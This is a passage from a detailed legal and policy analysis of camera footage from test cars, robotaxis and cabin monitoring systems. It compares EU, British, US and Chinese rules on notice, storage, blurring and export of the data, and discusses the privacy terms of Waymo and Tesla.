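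Repeated filming could be a bigger concern for robotaxis than for test cars. A test car may pass a school twice in a week, while a robotaxi fleet might pass it hundreds of times and film the same children on their way home. The position paper covers only development drives, but a company assessing the risks of a robotaxi service would struggle to explain why the paper's concern about repetition didn't apply.

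The contracts depend on each company's role. A contractor that only follows instructions is a processor and needs the kind of contract Volkswagen lacked in 2019. A partner that helps decide why and how to film is a joint controller. Volkswagen's current privacy notices for test drives name several joint controllers. The *Datenschutzerklärung zur Videodatenaufzeichnung im Rahmen von Erprobungsfahrten* (April 2025) names two Continental companies. Under the *Datenschutzerklärung zur Forschung, Entwicklung und Erprobung sowie Absicherung von Fahrerassistenzsystemen* (January 2025), Volkswagen and Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving systems, are jointly responsible for collecting the pictures and storing them in the cloud, and each is then responsible for its own use of them. Someone filmed on such a drive can turn to either company about the collection.

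Access to footage becomes harder to control as more companies take part. IAV, a Berlin engineering firm that carries out camera drives for automated driving, limits access to employees who need the footage for their work. But this may still include people on several continents, because IAV's *Datenschutzhinweise Entwicklungsfahrten*, updated in July 2026, also provides for remote access by group companies on joint projects and lists subsidiaries in countries including the United States, China and India. IAV relies on the European Commission's standard contractual clauses to protect the data there.

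### The judgment on ticket inspectors' cameras

On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU settled much of a years-long dispute among lawyers about how soon a company must inform the people it films. The case came from the Stockholm public transport system.

The transport company had given its ticket inspectors body cameras that recorded video and sound throughout their shifts. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026), each camera overwrote its recording after one minute unless the inspector pressed a button, which inspectors did when they issued a fine or felt threatened. A dashcam with a short buffer works similarly. The Swedish data protection authority fined the company 16 million kronor (about 1.42 million euros), including 4 million kronor for giving passengers too little information.

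The dispute was about which of two GDPR articles applied. Article 13 requires a company that collects data from the person concerned to inform that person at the time. Article 14, which covers data from other sources, lets the company inform people later, or not at all if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The transport company argued that Article 14 applied because it had collected the data indirectly. According to *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026), a first court upheld the fine, but an appeal court annulled it, relying partly on the judgment about Ryneš's home camera. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the EU court for an interpretation.

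The judges decided that Article 13 applied because a camera collects data directly from the person it films, even if that person does nothing and doesn't know they are being filmed. They found that the Ryneš case had not settled the point, and were concerned that delayed notice could allow hidden surveillance.

A company doesn't have to give all the information at once in the same place. The press release, Court of Justice of the EU's *GDPR* (2025), describes two layers. A warning sign can carry the most important information, and the rest can be somewhere easily accessible. Between them, the two layers have to cover:

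- who the controller is and how to contact it
- the purpose of the filming and its legal basis
- who receives the data
- how long the controller stores the data
- the right to request access and erasure.

The Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026) concerns body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on public transport and does not mention cars. The Swedish court still has to decide what happens to the fine.

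The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2025) argue in *Cameras just became a transparency problem* that the same reasoning extends to vehicle cameras, dashcams and sentry modes. They add that Austria's Federal Administrative Court had already applied Article 13 to footage from vehicles. On this view, a company can't avoid giving notice by arguing that informing thousands of passers-by would take disproportionate effort, because that exception exists only in Article 14.

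The inference about which article applies is convincing. The Court looked at where the data come from, and a pedestrian's image comes from the pedestrian whether the camera is worn on a jacket or mounted on a car roof. It is less clear how to comply when the camera is on a car. An inspector can answer a passenger's questions in person, and a transport company can put signs at the doors, but the Court did not have to consider someone who is filmed before they can read any sign.

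The judgment also affects cars that delete their pictures immediately, like the Mercedes that the Baden-Württemberg authority inspected. If the GDPR applies to pictures that exist for a fraction of a second, Article 13 probably does too, and every car with such a system would need a way to inform people on the pavement. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to insist that such a system processes no personal data.

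### Informing a pedestrian from a moving car

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so someone who can read a sign on its door from 20 metres away has less than two seconds before the car passes. By then, its front camera has filmed them. A QR code on the door is of little use unless the car stops. Blind pedestrians can't read a sign at all, and it is hard for anyone to read at night.

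Regulators treat signs on test cars as the normal way to give notice of filming, as in the Austrian research permit and the Volkswagen case. However, the authority in Saxony-Anhalt doubted that a moving car can carry a proper sign. No court has yet settled how large a sign must be or on which sides of the car it must appear.

The sign should probably show a camera symbol and a company name or short web address, all large and visible from every side. People can take these in as a car passes, but they can't read a legal basis and a list of recipients. The remaining information can go online, so that people can look it up later and contact the company.

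Without notice, people often can't use their other rights. IAV relies on a GDPR rule for controllers that don't need to identify the people in their data, as does Volkswagen in its notice with Mobileye. Anyone who wants to see or delete pictures of themselves may therefore have to supply the time and place of the recording, which a pedestrian who didn't notice the car can't do. A public map or log of where a company's test cars have filmed would help such people more than a larger sign.

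IAV also states that it cannot identify the people in its recordings. This is hard to accept fully, because IAV warns in the same notice that its cameras may capture nameplates on front doors.

Customers' cars are a harder case because they carry no signs. Volkswagen planned to collect short sequences of images and sensor data from them, beginning in Germany in the last quarter of 2024, according to *Datenschutzbehörden im Austausch mit der Volkswagen AG über neuartige Datenverarbeitung in Kundenfahrzeugen* (2024), an announcement by the Bavarian authority BayLDA. Narrowly defined events such as emergency braking or a sudden swerve would trigger collection, with no continuous transfer. The authorities called the car user's consent the central condition and said the plan raised further data protection questions.

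Informing passers-by seems difficult, since a pedestrian for whom a car brakes has seen no sign that it is filming. Private cars could carry a small camera symbol, but pedestrians would learn nothing useful from it once most cars had one. Limiting what triggers a recording and keeping clips short would probably protect people better, but would not replace the notice that Article 13 of the GDPR requires.

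### How long companies keep the footage

None of the current notices gives a storage period in months or years:

| Notice | Normal storage | Latest point for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| IAV, July 2026 | as long as its projects require, and where necessary for product liability; then anonymised or deleted | no date |
| Volkswagen with Continental, April 2025 | as long as the purpose requires; possibly longer to fix faults after a system goes on sale or to preserve evidence | when the limitation periods for legal claims expire |
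| Volkswagen with Mobileye, January 2025 | as long as the purpose requires, then deleted or anonymised; possibly longer for quality assurance and fixing faults | when the purpose no longer applies |

The GDPR allows a company to state the criteria for its storage period if it can't state the period itself, so these notices are not necessarily unlawful. But "as long as the purpose requires" only repeats the legal requirement. The notice with Continental comes closest to setting a real limit, though a passer-by would have to know which legal claims the companies mean to work out when the storage period ends.

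Developers have a reasonable argument for storing footage for a long time. If a driving system fails to recognise a cyclist three years after it goes on sale, engineers will want to know which footage it learned from and to test the corrected version on the same scenes. The company may also need the footage to defend itself in court. These reasons apply only to the scenes the company used for training or testing, and it could delete the rest within weeks of choosing those scenes. A notice that gave a short storage period for raw footage and a longer one for selected scenes would be more informative than any of these three.

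### Blurring and training images

The Lower Saxony authority accepts that developers need unaltered pictures, even though blurring faces and number plates before storage would remove much of the problem. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the authority's guidance assumes that training data must show situations as cars would normally encounter them, and that pixelated images would not train the system properly. Legitimate interest can then justify the recording, and the developer's case is stronger because it isn't trying to identify anyone. The developer must still mark its vehicles, carry out an impact assessment and take suitable protective measures.

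The Austrian research institute refused to blur faces for much the same reason. The argument is plausible for faces, and a developer might add that where a pedestrian is looking helps predict whether they will step into the road. It is much weaker for number plates, because a car needs to recognise the vehicle in front but hardly ever needs to read its plate.

The need for unblurred footage also depends on how it is used. A team working on lane markings doesn't need to see faces, and neither do most outside contractors who only check whether a clip shows rain. IAV partly follows this approach. It anonymises recordings that remain useful for the project in that form, and sends them to service providers in anonymous or pseudonymised form where possible and appropriate. A sensible default would be to blur all recordings and keep a separate, closely guarded set of originals for the tasks that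 need them.

Blurring faces doesn't hide when and where the footage was recorded, which can be enough to identify someone. A company that promises to "anonymise" its footage therefore has to deal with the time and place too.

### The proposed rules on AI training

The EU may soon add a rule on AI training to the GDPR. In its Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to train or operate AI, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. An earlier draft by the member states would have moved this rule from the binding articles into a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law. The law firm Noerr criticised that draft in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* because it wanted the legal certainty of an article.

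The position that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 again includes an article on processing by AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would keep the balancing of interests and require safeguards and a right to object for all such processing, whatever the legal ground. Training material could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties.

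None of this is law yet. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that. Germany's objections were mostly about other matters, including trade secret protection and the lack of a prior study of the effects.

For street filming, the new article would mostly confirm current practice. IAV and Volkswagen already rely on legitimate interest, and Lower Saxony accepted the purpose of Volkswagen's drives in 2022. The rule on sensitive data could have more effect, because a street camera will eventually film someone leaving a clinic. A separate proposal would treat pseudonymised data as not personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. That would help a supplier that receives speed and braking data under a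 code number, but would do little for one that receives video with clear faces.

Two smaller changes would affect people in the footage more directly. A company would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk to those affected, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. It could also refuse unfounded or excessive access requests more easily.

The German authorities want the reform to go further. In Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a resolution of 12 December, they welcomed the aim of more legal certainty but asked for specific legal grounds for AI, with clear prohibitions. One situation they mention is a company reusing data collected for another purpose to develop its own specialised model. That would fit a carmaker that trains its software on clips recorded for crash analysis. The general rule in the member states' position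 leaves such a case to the balancing test.

The authorities also proposed a duty to tell people expressly that an AI system processes their data, which the GDPR does not currently require. For a test car, the company could add a line to its online notice. Deletion is harder, because a company can remove a pedestrian's picture from its archive but may have to retrain the model to remove the picture's influence. The authorities therefore asked lawmakers to consider equivalent protection where deletion would take disproportionate effort. Their example was a large language model, which may repeat personal details from its training data. That risk is probably smaller with software that only reports a pedestrian at the edge of the road, so for street footage the archive of original pictures deserves more attention than the model.

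## Filming the street in the United States, Britain and China

In Europe, a company needs a legal ground before it films a pedestrian, but in the United States it may film from a public road unless a specific rule forbids it. Britain kept the European approach when it left the EU. China protects pedestrians' faces and also treats street pictures as a matter of national security.

### Why filming from the road is generally lawful in the United States

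The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. A pedestrian who objects to being filmed would usually have to sue for "intrusion upon seclusion", a deliberate intrusion into someone's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, covers this claim in section 652B. Its commentary rules out liability for photographing someone walking on a public highway, because that person is not in seclusion. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the First Amendment protects filming police officers at work in public, so an outright state ban on street filming would face constitutional objections.

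*Boring v. Google* (2010) shows that this claim poses little risk to companies that run camera cars. A Google Street View car drove up a private road near Pittsburgh and photographed the home of Aaron and Christine Boring. A federal appeals court dismissed their privacy claim because any visitor could have seen the outside of the house, but it let them sue for trespass, for which they eventually received one dollar. A robotaxi operator runs the same small risk when one of its cars turns round in a private driveway.

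The older cases give little guidance on robotaxi fleets, which could film the same street so often that a company could work out when somebody leaves home each day.

### State privacy laws and public information

State consumer privacy laws come closest to filling this gap. The best known is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses and some that trade heavily in data, so it does not cover a private driver with a dashcam. The Act does not require the companies it covers to get consent before filming, but they must tell people what they collect and how long they keep it, and answer requests to see or delete the data.

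It is uncertain whether these duties cover footage of pedestrians' faces. Section 1798.140 of the California Civil Code excludes "publicly available" information, which includes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. A robotaxi company could argue that people make their faces available in this way by walking down a street. But the wording fits a public social media profile better than a walk to the doctor, and a stored clip preserves the time and place, which a passer-by would soon forget. The exclusion never covers biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

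The Californian law also protects information about households. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for Britain's transport department, Chapman (2023) concluded that automated vehicles might therefore have to anonymise the properties they pass. That seems to go too far for an ordinary house front, because the law defines a household as a group of people who live together, and a picture of a building does not necessarily reveal anything about them.

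Other states have similar laws with similar exceptions. The laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect on 1 January 2026. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, could cause the most difficulty for robotaxi companies. It limits the collection of personal data to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service requested by the person the data is about. Passers-by have not requested a taxi ride, so a literal reading would bar companies from collecting identifiable pictures of them unless the companies can rely on an exception, such as the one for publicly available information.

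Since 1 January 2026, California has also required businesses to assess the risks before certain kinds of processing, including using personal information to train facial recognition. A pedestrian usually can't sue under any of these laws merely for being filmed. State authorities enforce them.

### When software analyses faces

Illinois lets individuals sue under its Biometric Information Privacy Act (740 ILCS 14), which excludes photographs but covers a "scan of hand or face geometry". Before a company collects such a scan, it must explain the purpose and storage period in writing and obtain a written release, which isn't possible for people a moving car passes. The statute sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that victims need not show any further harm.

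An August 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly scans them by the same method. A fleet that negligently scanned the faces of 10,000 pedestrians in Chicago would now risk $10 million, even if it scanned each of them 100 times. Under the earlier law, those scans could in theory have produced claims for $1 billion.

Detecting a pedestrian probably doesn't trigger the statute. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because Meta had analysed his face in photographs his friends uploaded. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the statute protects non-users too, which matters for people on the street. But he lost because the numerical "face signatures" could not identify anyone. On that reasoning, software needs no release to mark a shape as a pedestrian, and perhaps none to estimate where the person is looking.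 Illinois courts do not have to follow this reading. A company that matched faces across trips to recognise the same person would be much more likely to violate the statute.

Texas also requires notice and consent before a business captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026, its law (section 503.001 of the Business and Commerce Code) has exempted biometric data used to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. A robotaxi developer therefore has more freedom in Texas than in Illinois.

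Rules specific to automated vehicles add little protection for people outside the car. Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code requires manufacturers to tell buyers what information the technology collects, but does not mention pedestrians. California's law on number plate readers may be more useful to people outside the car. It covers mobile cameras whose software turns plates into a searchable database, and requires the operator to publish a usage policy and secure the data. It does not cover a robotaxi that films plates without reading them.

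### Britain: European rules and advice on storage

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, alongside the Data Protection Act 2018, so the questions about controllers, household use, necessity and competing interests are much the same as in the EU. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers vehicle cameras in its guidance on video surveillance and expects much the same notice, risk assessment and deletion as EU law requires. The ICO considers that data protection law applies to home cameras once they film beyond the owner's boundary.

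In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a judge at Oxford County Court applied that law separately to each of a man's home security cameras after a neighbour complained. The judge accepted video from a doorbell that caught passers-by incidentally, but not from a camera that filmed the neighbour's gate and parking space. The judge also found that the devices picked up sound from too far away. The decision does not bind other courts, but it supports stricter treatment of cameras on parked cars than on moving ones, as in parts of the EU.

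Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that needs to process personal data to detect or investigate a crime no longer has to weigh that purpose against the interests of the people filmed. This change, in force since February 2026, would help justify processing a clip of a hit-and-run, but not an archive of ordinary streets.

Chapman's advice to the government on low-speed automated vehicles is more specific, but it is not law. It recommends that the vehicle blur faces and number plates as it records, where possible. An operator that leaves them unblurred should have to justify doing so. Even an operator that needs clear images to analyse where pedestrians are looking should remove the identifying details afterwards. The vehicle should carry signs, and the operator should give the public a contact for complaints.

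The same advice includes keeping "in-use" data, which show how the vehicle behaved around other objects, for seven years. Chapman assumes that these data contain little that identifies anyone else, so the advice is not permission to store street video for that long. The seven years are made up of the six allowed for many contract and property damage claims, plus one for investigation. Personal injury claims normally have a three-year limit, and Britain's law reform advisers had proposed keeping records of when the automated system was on for 39 months.

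The suggested period depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Storage period suggested by Chapman |
|---|---|
| Live driving decisions | only until the decision, or much less than an hour |
| Safety monitoring and insurance claims | seven years |
| Improving the driving software | as short as possible, though perhaps a few years |
| Surveillance footage in general | beyond 31 days only with a declared purpose and need |

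The difference between the first two rows is sensible. Keeping video for seven years is harder to accept when it shows people who had nothing to do with a crash, since a log of speeds and distances would be enough for most safety monitoring. Chapman attributes the 31-day figure to the UK GDPR, which sets no number of days. Chapman also treats the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice as binding on operators, but it binds police forces and local authorities, while private companies follow it voluntarily.

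The British government has not yet turned such advice into detailed rules under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It asked for evidence on the rules on 4 December 2025. *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (Lightwood, 2025) lists data protection among the safeguards the rules should uphold.

Companies may send British footage abroad if the destination offers adequate protection. Britain accepts that this is true of EU countries and of American companies that have joined the UK–US data bridge scheme. To send footage to other recipients, a company usually needs approved contract terms and a risk assessment.

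### China: faces, sensitive places and maps

China has had special rules for car data since 1 October 2021. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021) lists them as valid, despite the words "trial implementation" in their title. Later standards and guidelines have added detail.

China's car privacy regulation encourages companies to process data inside the vehicle unless they need to send it out, and to collect nothing unless the driver chooses otherwise. Future of Privacy Forum's *China’s Car Privacy and Security Regulation is Effective on October 1, 2021* (2021) describes these as recommended practices. The rule for people outside the car is stricter. If a company films them for driving safety, cannot obtain their consent and sends the data out of the vehicle, it must anonymise the data, which it can do by deleting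 pictures that identify people or obscuring their faces.

Developers in the EU can sometimes keep faces unblurred in images used for training. In China, this is much harder for images of public streets once they leave the car.

Clear pictures may also be "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security, the public interest or people's rights if leaked or misused. The 2021 provisions include video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates. A company that handles important data must assess the risks, file a yearly report and store the data in China. It may send the data abroad only if its business requires it and the transfer has passed a government security assessment.

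Companies found some of these categories too vague. On 30 January 2026, eight government departments issued guidelines for exporting car data, which 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *行稳致远*, explain in detail. The authors, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, connect the guidelines' thresholds for faces and plates with GB/T 44464-2024, a national standard on car data:

- A face counts if the shortest side of the box around it measures at least 32 pixels. The standard calls for anonymisation if more than half of the face is also visible, with the eyes, nose or mouth clear.
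- A number plate counts from 16 pixels. The standard calls for anonymisation if nothing covers the plate and every character is readable.

Suppose a camera takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide across a 60-degree view. A face 16 centimetres wide reaches 32 pixels at about 19 metres, and a plate 14 centimetres high reaches 16 pixels at about 33 metres. The software could therefore leave most distant pedestrians unblurred. With a higher-resolution camera, it would have to blur people further away.

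Blurring does not free every picture from control. The guidelines also treat the following as important data, as 段 and colleagues set out:

- data that show or reveal military zones, defence facilities or Party and government offices at county level and above
- data on the scene of a traffic accident or on police work there
- traffic data covering at least one whole junction for more than a month
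- sets drawn from more than 2,000 hours of original video or 10 million original pictures
- outside pictures, radar data and location tracks collected by 100,000 or more vehicles.

The accident rule could obstruct a crash investigation. If a foreign manufacturer's engineers need footage to find out why a car hit a cyclist, blurring the cyclist's face may not be enough to let them see it, because the scene itself may be "important data."

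The export rules also apply to video stored on a server in Shanghai if someone abroad can view or download it, according to *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, Geopolitechs' translation of the guidelines. A manufacturer in Stuttgart would therefore have to block its staff from the archive or apply for an assessment. Companies must keep logs of their exports for at least three years. The exemptions for small amounts of personal data do not cover important data.

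China also restricts mapping to licensed companies, and a car that records images or lidar point clouds with coordinates is collecting the raw material for a map. 段 and colleagues note that a licensed company must in principle carry out the collection, storage and processing as well as the map-making, so a carmaker without a licence needs a partner that has one. To export such data, the company must obtain mapping approval or a map review before applying for the security assessment. According to the lawyers, this data rarely leaves China in practice.

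The new thresholds make the law more predictable, but complying with it is still burdensome. Huld, in *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, considers foreign car companies very likely to hold important data and the export process cumbersome and costly. China will also require newly approved models with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management from January 2027, according to Kong (2026) in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. This requirement is hard to reconcile with collecting nothing by default.

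### The American rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The United States has the same worry about Chinese cars that China has about foreign access to its streets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a rule in force since 17 March 2025, restricts Chinese and Russian technology because either country could extract sensitive data from connected vehicles or take control of them remotely.

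The rule focuses on the equipment and software a car uses to communicate with the outside world, for instance by mobile network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and on the software of automated driving systems. The Bureau first considered six systems, including driver assistance, but narrowed the list to these two after companies objected.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the software ban applies from model year 2027 and the hardware ban from model year 2030, or from 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. Manufacturers with close enough links to China or Russia may not sell new connected cars containing these systems from model year 2027, even if they build them in the United States. Hogan Lovells points out that they also may not offer commercial services with automated vehicles, which keeps Chinese robotaxi companies out of the US market.

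The rule changes very little for pedestrians. It bars certain suppliers but doesn't limit what an American company films or how long it keeps the footage. It also doesn't ban Chinese cameras or lidar units themselves, because for automated driving it covers only the software. The rationale is that a sensor is less dangerous if the software used with it and its connection to the outside come from someone else.

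A separate Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202), in force since April 2025, prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia or four other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The rule covers, among other data, biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people and precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. It covers any amount of location data from listed government areas, similar to China's treatment of sensitive sites.

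Congress may go further. The Connected Vehicle Security Act would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. Cappelletti and Tang's *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (2026) reported that the bill stalled in September because Senator Rand Paul feared it would apply to Mercedes-Benz. The bill limited Chinese ownership to 15%, and Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz. Leading supporters from both chambers have since reached an agreement, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), published on 3 December. The bill is not yet law. In *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, Stumpf expected a House vote the following week, which would require a two-thirds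 majority.

### One clip of a pedestrian in three countries

Suppose a robotaxi company saves 30 seconds of video with the time and coordinates. The video shows a pedestrian's face, which is sharp and 60 pixels wide. No accident has happened, and engineers abroad want to see the clip.

| | May the company keep it? | Must it blur the face? | May the clip leave the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | generally yes, with no fixed limit; state law may require notice and deletion on request | generally no; scanning the face to identify the person requires a written release in Illinois | generally yes; federal limits concern bulk data and listed government areas, and six countries including China and Russia |
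| Britain | yes, while it has a legitimate interest that the pedestrian's rights do not outweigh | no fixed duty, but it needs a good reason to leave the face clear | yes, to a country or company with adequate protection, or under approved contract terms |
| China | outside the car, only an anonymised version without the pedestrian's consent, and normally on a server in China | yes, before the clip leaves the car | with a clear face, only after a security assessment; even when blurred, the coordinates may require mapping approval |

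The company could use one design in all three countries if the car blurred faces and removed exact coordinates before uploading the clip. This would make the clip less useful for training, and American law would rarely require it. It could also destroy evidence if the clip showed a collision. An injured cyclist may need a clear picture of a witness and the car's exact position, so the company would have to keep a protected original in the country where the crash happened.

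## Filming passengers and drivers inside the car

A robotaxi passenger has at least chosen to get in, while a pedestrian has no say in whether a passing car films them. But a cabin camera can serve three purposes, and someone who accepts one may object to another.

| Purpose | What the camera records | Does it leave the car? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a driver watches the road | where the driver is looking | not from the system that EU law requires; from a private Tesla, only if someone has enabled data sharing | the driver, by switching off the warning or not using the feature |
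| Protecting and policing a robotaxi | the cabin and everyone in it | yes, when staff need to see it | nobody, except by not riding |
| Improving products | clips of drivers or passengers | yes | depends on the company and country |

### The European distraction warning

Since 7 July 2026, every newly registered car in the EU has needed a system that warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. New models have needed one since 7 July 2024, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation. *Vision for zero deaths in European traffic* (2026), by the international association of fire services (CTIF), first describes driver-monitoring cameras as mandatory, then notes that the law does not explicitly require infrared cameras.

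The technical rules in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a system that follows the driver's gaze by day and night. They allow the system to use cameras in the car but do not explicitly require them. Most manufacturers will fit a camera because it is hard to follow someone's gaze without one.

The system must react when the driver looks well below the windscreen, for example at a phone in their lap. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn them within 3.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 49 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Either limit can be up to 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions. Depending on the manufacturer, the driver can switch off the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

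Under EU law, the system must not identify the driver, and it may keep only the data it needs to work within a "closed loop". Article 6 of the parent law, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, also bars third parties from accessing the data at any time and requires its deletion immediately after processing. A system that complies therefore has no film of the driver to send to an insurer and little data that could serve as crash evidence. These limits are stricter than suggested by the fears CTIF reports of "always-on" surveillance and of manufacturers outside the EU, including in China, gaining access to the data.

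These limits apply to the warning system, but not to every use of the same camera. The European Commission's rules let the warning switch off automatically while a driver assistance system with its own suitable monitoring is running. The rules for that assistance system and the GDPR determine what its monitoring may store. A buyer who hears that EU law forbids storing cabin footage could therefore wrongly assume that the ban covers the assistance feature they use most on the motorway.

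The GDPR is particularly strict about health data. Mulder and Vellinga (2021), in *Exploring data protection challenges of automated driving*, point out that eye movements, heart rate and breathing can reveal a driver's health as well as their alertness. While a single glance at a phone reveals nothing medical, a stored record of someone nodding off every afternoon might. In that case, legitimate interest would not be enough, and the company would normally need explicit consent. Mulder and Vellinga also want companies to tell users whether they collect such data out of necessity or for convenience.

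Similar systems may spread beyond Europe. In March 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). In the United States, a driver may be able to sue under the Illinois biometric law. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal court let a truck driver sue the supplier of a cabin camera that allegedly scanned his face.

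### What Waymo and Tesla record in a robotaxi

Waymo records video throughout the trip. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the Californian regulator, lists reasons including checking that cars are clean, finding lost items, helping in an emergency and checking that riders follow the rules. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, its camera is off by default "until needed".

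| | Waymo | Tesla Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Video | throughout the trip | for support requests, detecting who is in the car and emergencies; after the ride, to check for dirt and lost items |
| Sound | during support calls, or when a rider switches the microphones on | sent during support requests, or when needed to help in a safety event |
| Viewing by staff | support staff can review video and end a trip | the notice mentions operator assistance but not who may review recordings |
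| Storage | no fixed period | no fixed period |
| Use for training | yes | only if the rider opts in; on by default for early-access riders |

Tesla's terms are the more private of the two, but less so than "off by default" suggests. If the car uses the camera to detect occupants, the camera presumably has to be on during every ride. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, for its two-seater without a steering wheel, tells riders not to cover the camera because it helps track occupancy. If a safety driver is on board, the camera also monitors that person's attention. A green symbol on the rear screen shows when the camera is active, and an orange one shows when the microphone is.

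Tesla makes a large exception for early-access riders. By default, it collects cabin video and sound from these invited customers and their guests for testing and research. It calls the practice temporary but gives no end date.

Motor1's *'How Do They Know?:' Customers Try To Sneak 5th Person Into Waymo* describes a group that received a call about their extra passenger, an example of how a cabin can be policed. Waymo denies using facial recognition to identify riders, but counting them doesn't require identifying them.

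Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, described a similar arrangement in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support*. Three ceiling cameras covered the front and rear seats. Support staff could watch live during a call, and the car recorded sound only during these calls.

Some supervision is reasonable. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compares the camera to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. The comparison fits a live check after someone slashes a seat better than it fits stored video, because a driver forgets most passengers by the end of the shift, while Waymo may keep video for as long as it considers reasonably necessary. Deleting footage of uneventful rides within a few days would still leave time to find a lost phone or bill someone for damage.

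### Training and advertising

In 2025, Gizmodo reported on a leaked, unreleased page from Waymo's app that offered riders a way to opt out of having their personal information, including interior camera data linked to their identity, used to train generative AI. Waymo replied that the wording was a placeholder and that the feature would let riders opt out of data collection for machine learning. It confirmed that it used the data to train models for safety, cleanliness checks and similar purposes.

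Waymo's policy, updated in August 2026, does not list a training opt-out among riders' choices. In Europe, Waymo relies on consent for research with cabin recordings only "where legally required". Otherwise it relies on legitimate interest, so European riders can object. American riders have deletion rights in some states but no equally clear way to stop the use beforehand.

Tesla asks before it uses cabin video from private cars for development. According to *Cabin Camera*, a page of the Model 3 manual, pictures stay in the car unless someone enables data sharing. With sharing on, the car sends short cabin clips after a collision or similar event, without the vehicle identification number. According to the Chinese edition of the page, the pictures never leave the car, so Tesla can evidently sell a car that works without cabin uploads.

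In its Californian disclosures, Waymo says it may "sell" or "share" identifiers and records of online activity with advertising partners, but it does not list cabin video among the data it may sell or share. Riders can opt out in the app, but Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data* says the choice covers only that app and device, so someone who changes phones should check the setting again. Tesla says it does not sell personal data to anyone.

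### Why American law treats sound differently

In the United States, recording cabin sound is legally riskier for a company than recording silent video. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits secretly recording a private conversation unless at least one participant consents. That rule does not cover silent video, because it captures no words.

Under federal law, a human taxi driver who chats with a passenger can consent to recording the conversation because the driver is part of it. A robotaxi company is not part of a conversation between two friends in its car, so it needs permission from at least one of them to record it. During a support call, the company's own agent is a participant, which helps explain why Waymo, Tesla and Cruise all made such calls an exception.

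State law can require more. Section 632 of the California Penal Code requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, and victims can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater. A conversation is not confidential if the speakers should expect someone to record it, so a clear announcement at the start of a support call protects the company. Texas and Arizona generally accept one participant's consent. Georgia also restricts filming people in a "private place" without everyone's consent, although a robotaxi with a visible camera is probably not one.

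Under these rules, letting one person switch on the microphones for everyone in the car is a problem. Tesla's customer notice lets an owner share sound clips of up to one minute and makes the owner responsible for confirming that the other occupants agree. That may settle whether Tesla or the owner is to blame, but a colleague in the back seat who never heard about the setting has not consented.

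Companies can also change their terms on sound recording. Waymo promised on an older help page that the inside microphones were "never active unless Support is called during a ride". Its current policy also allows recording when a rider switches them on, which is still a narrow exception.

### When Tesla staff shared customers' recordings

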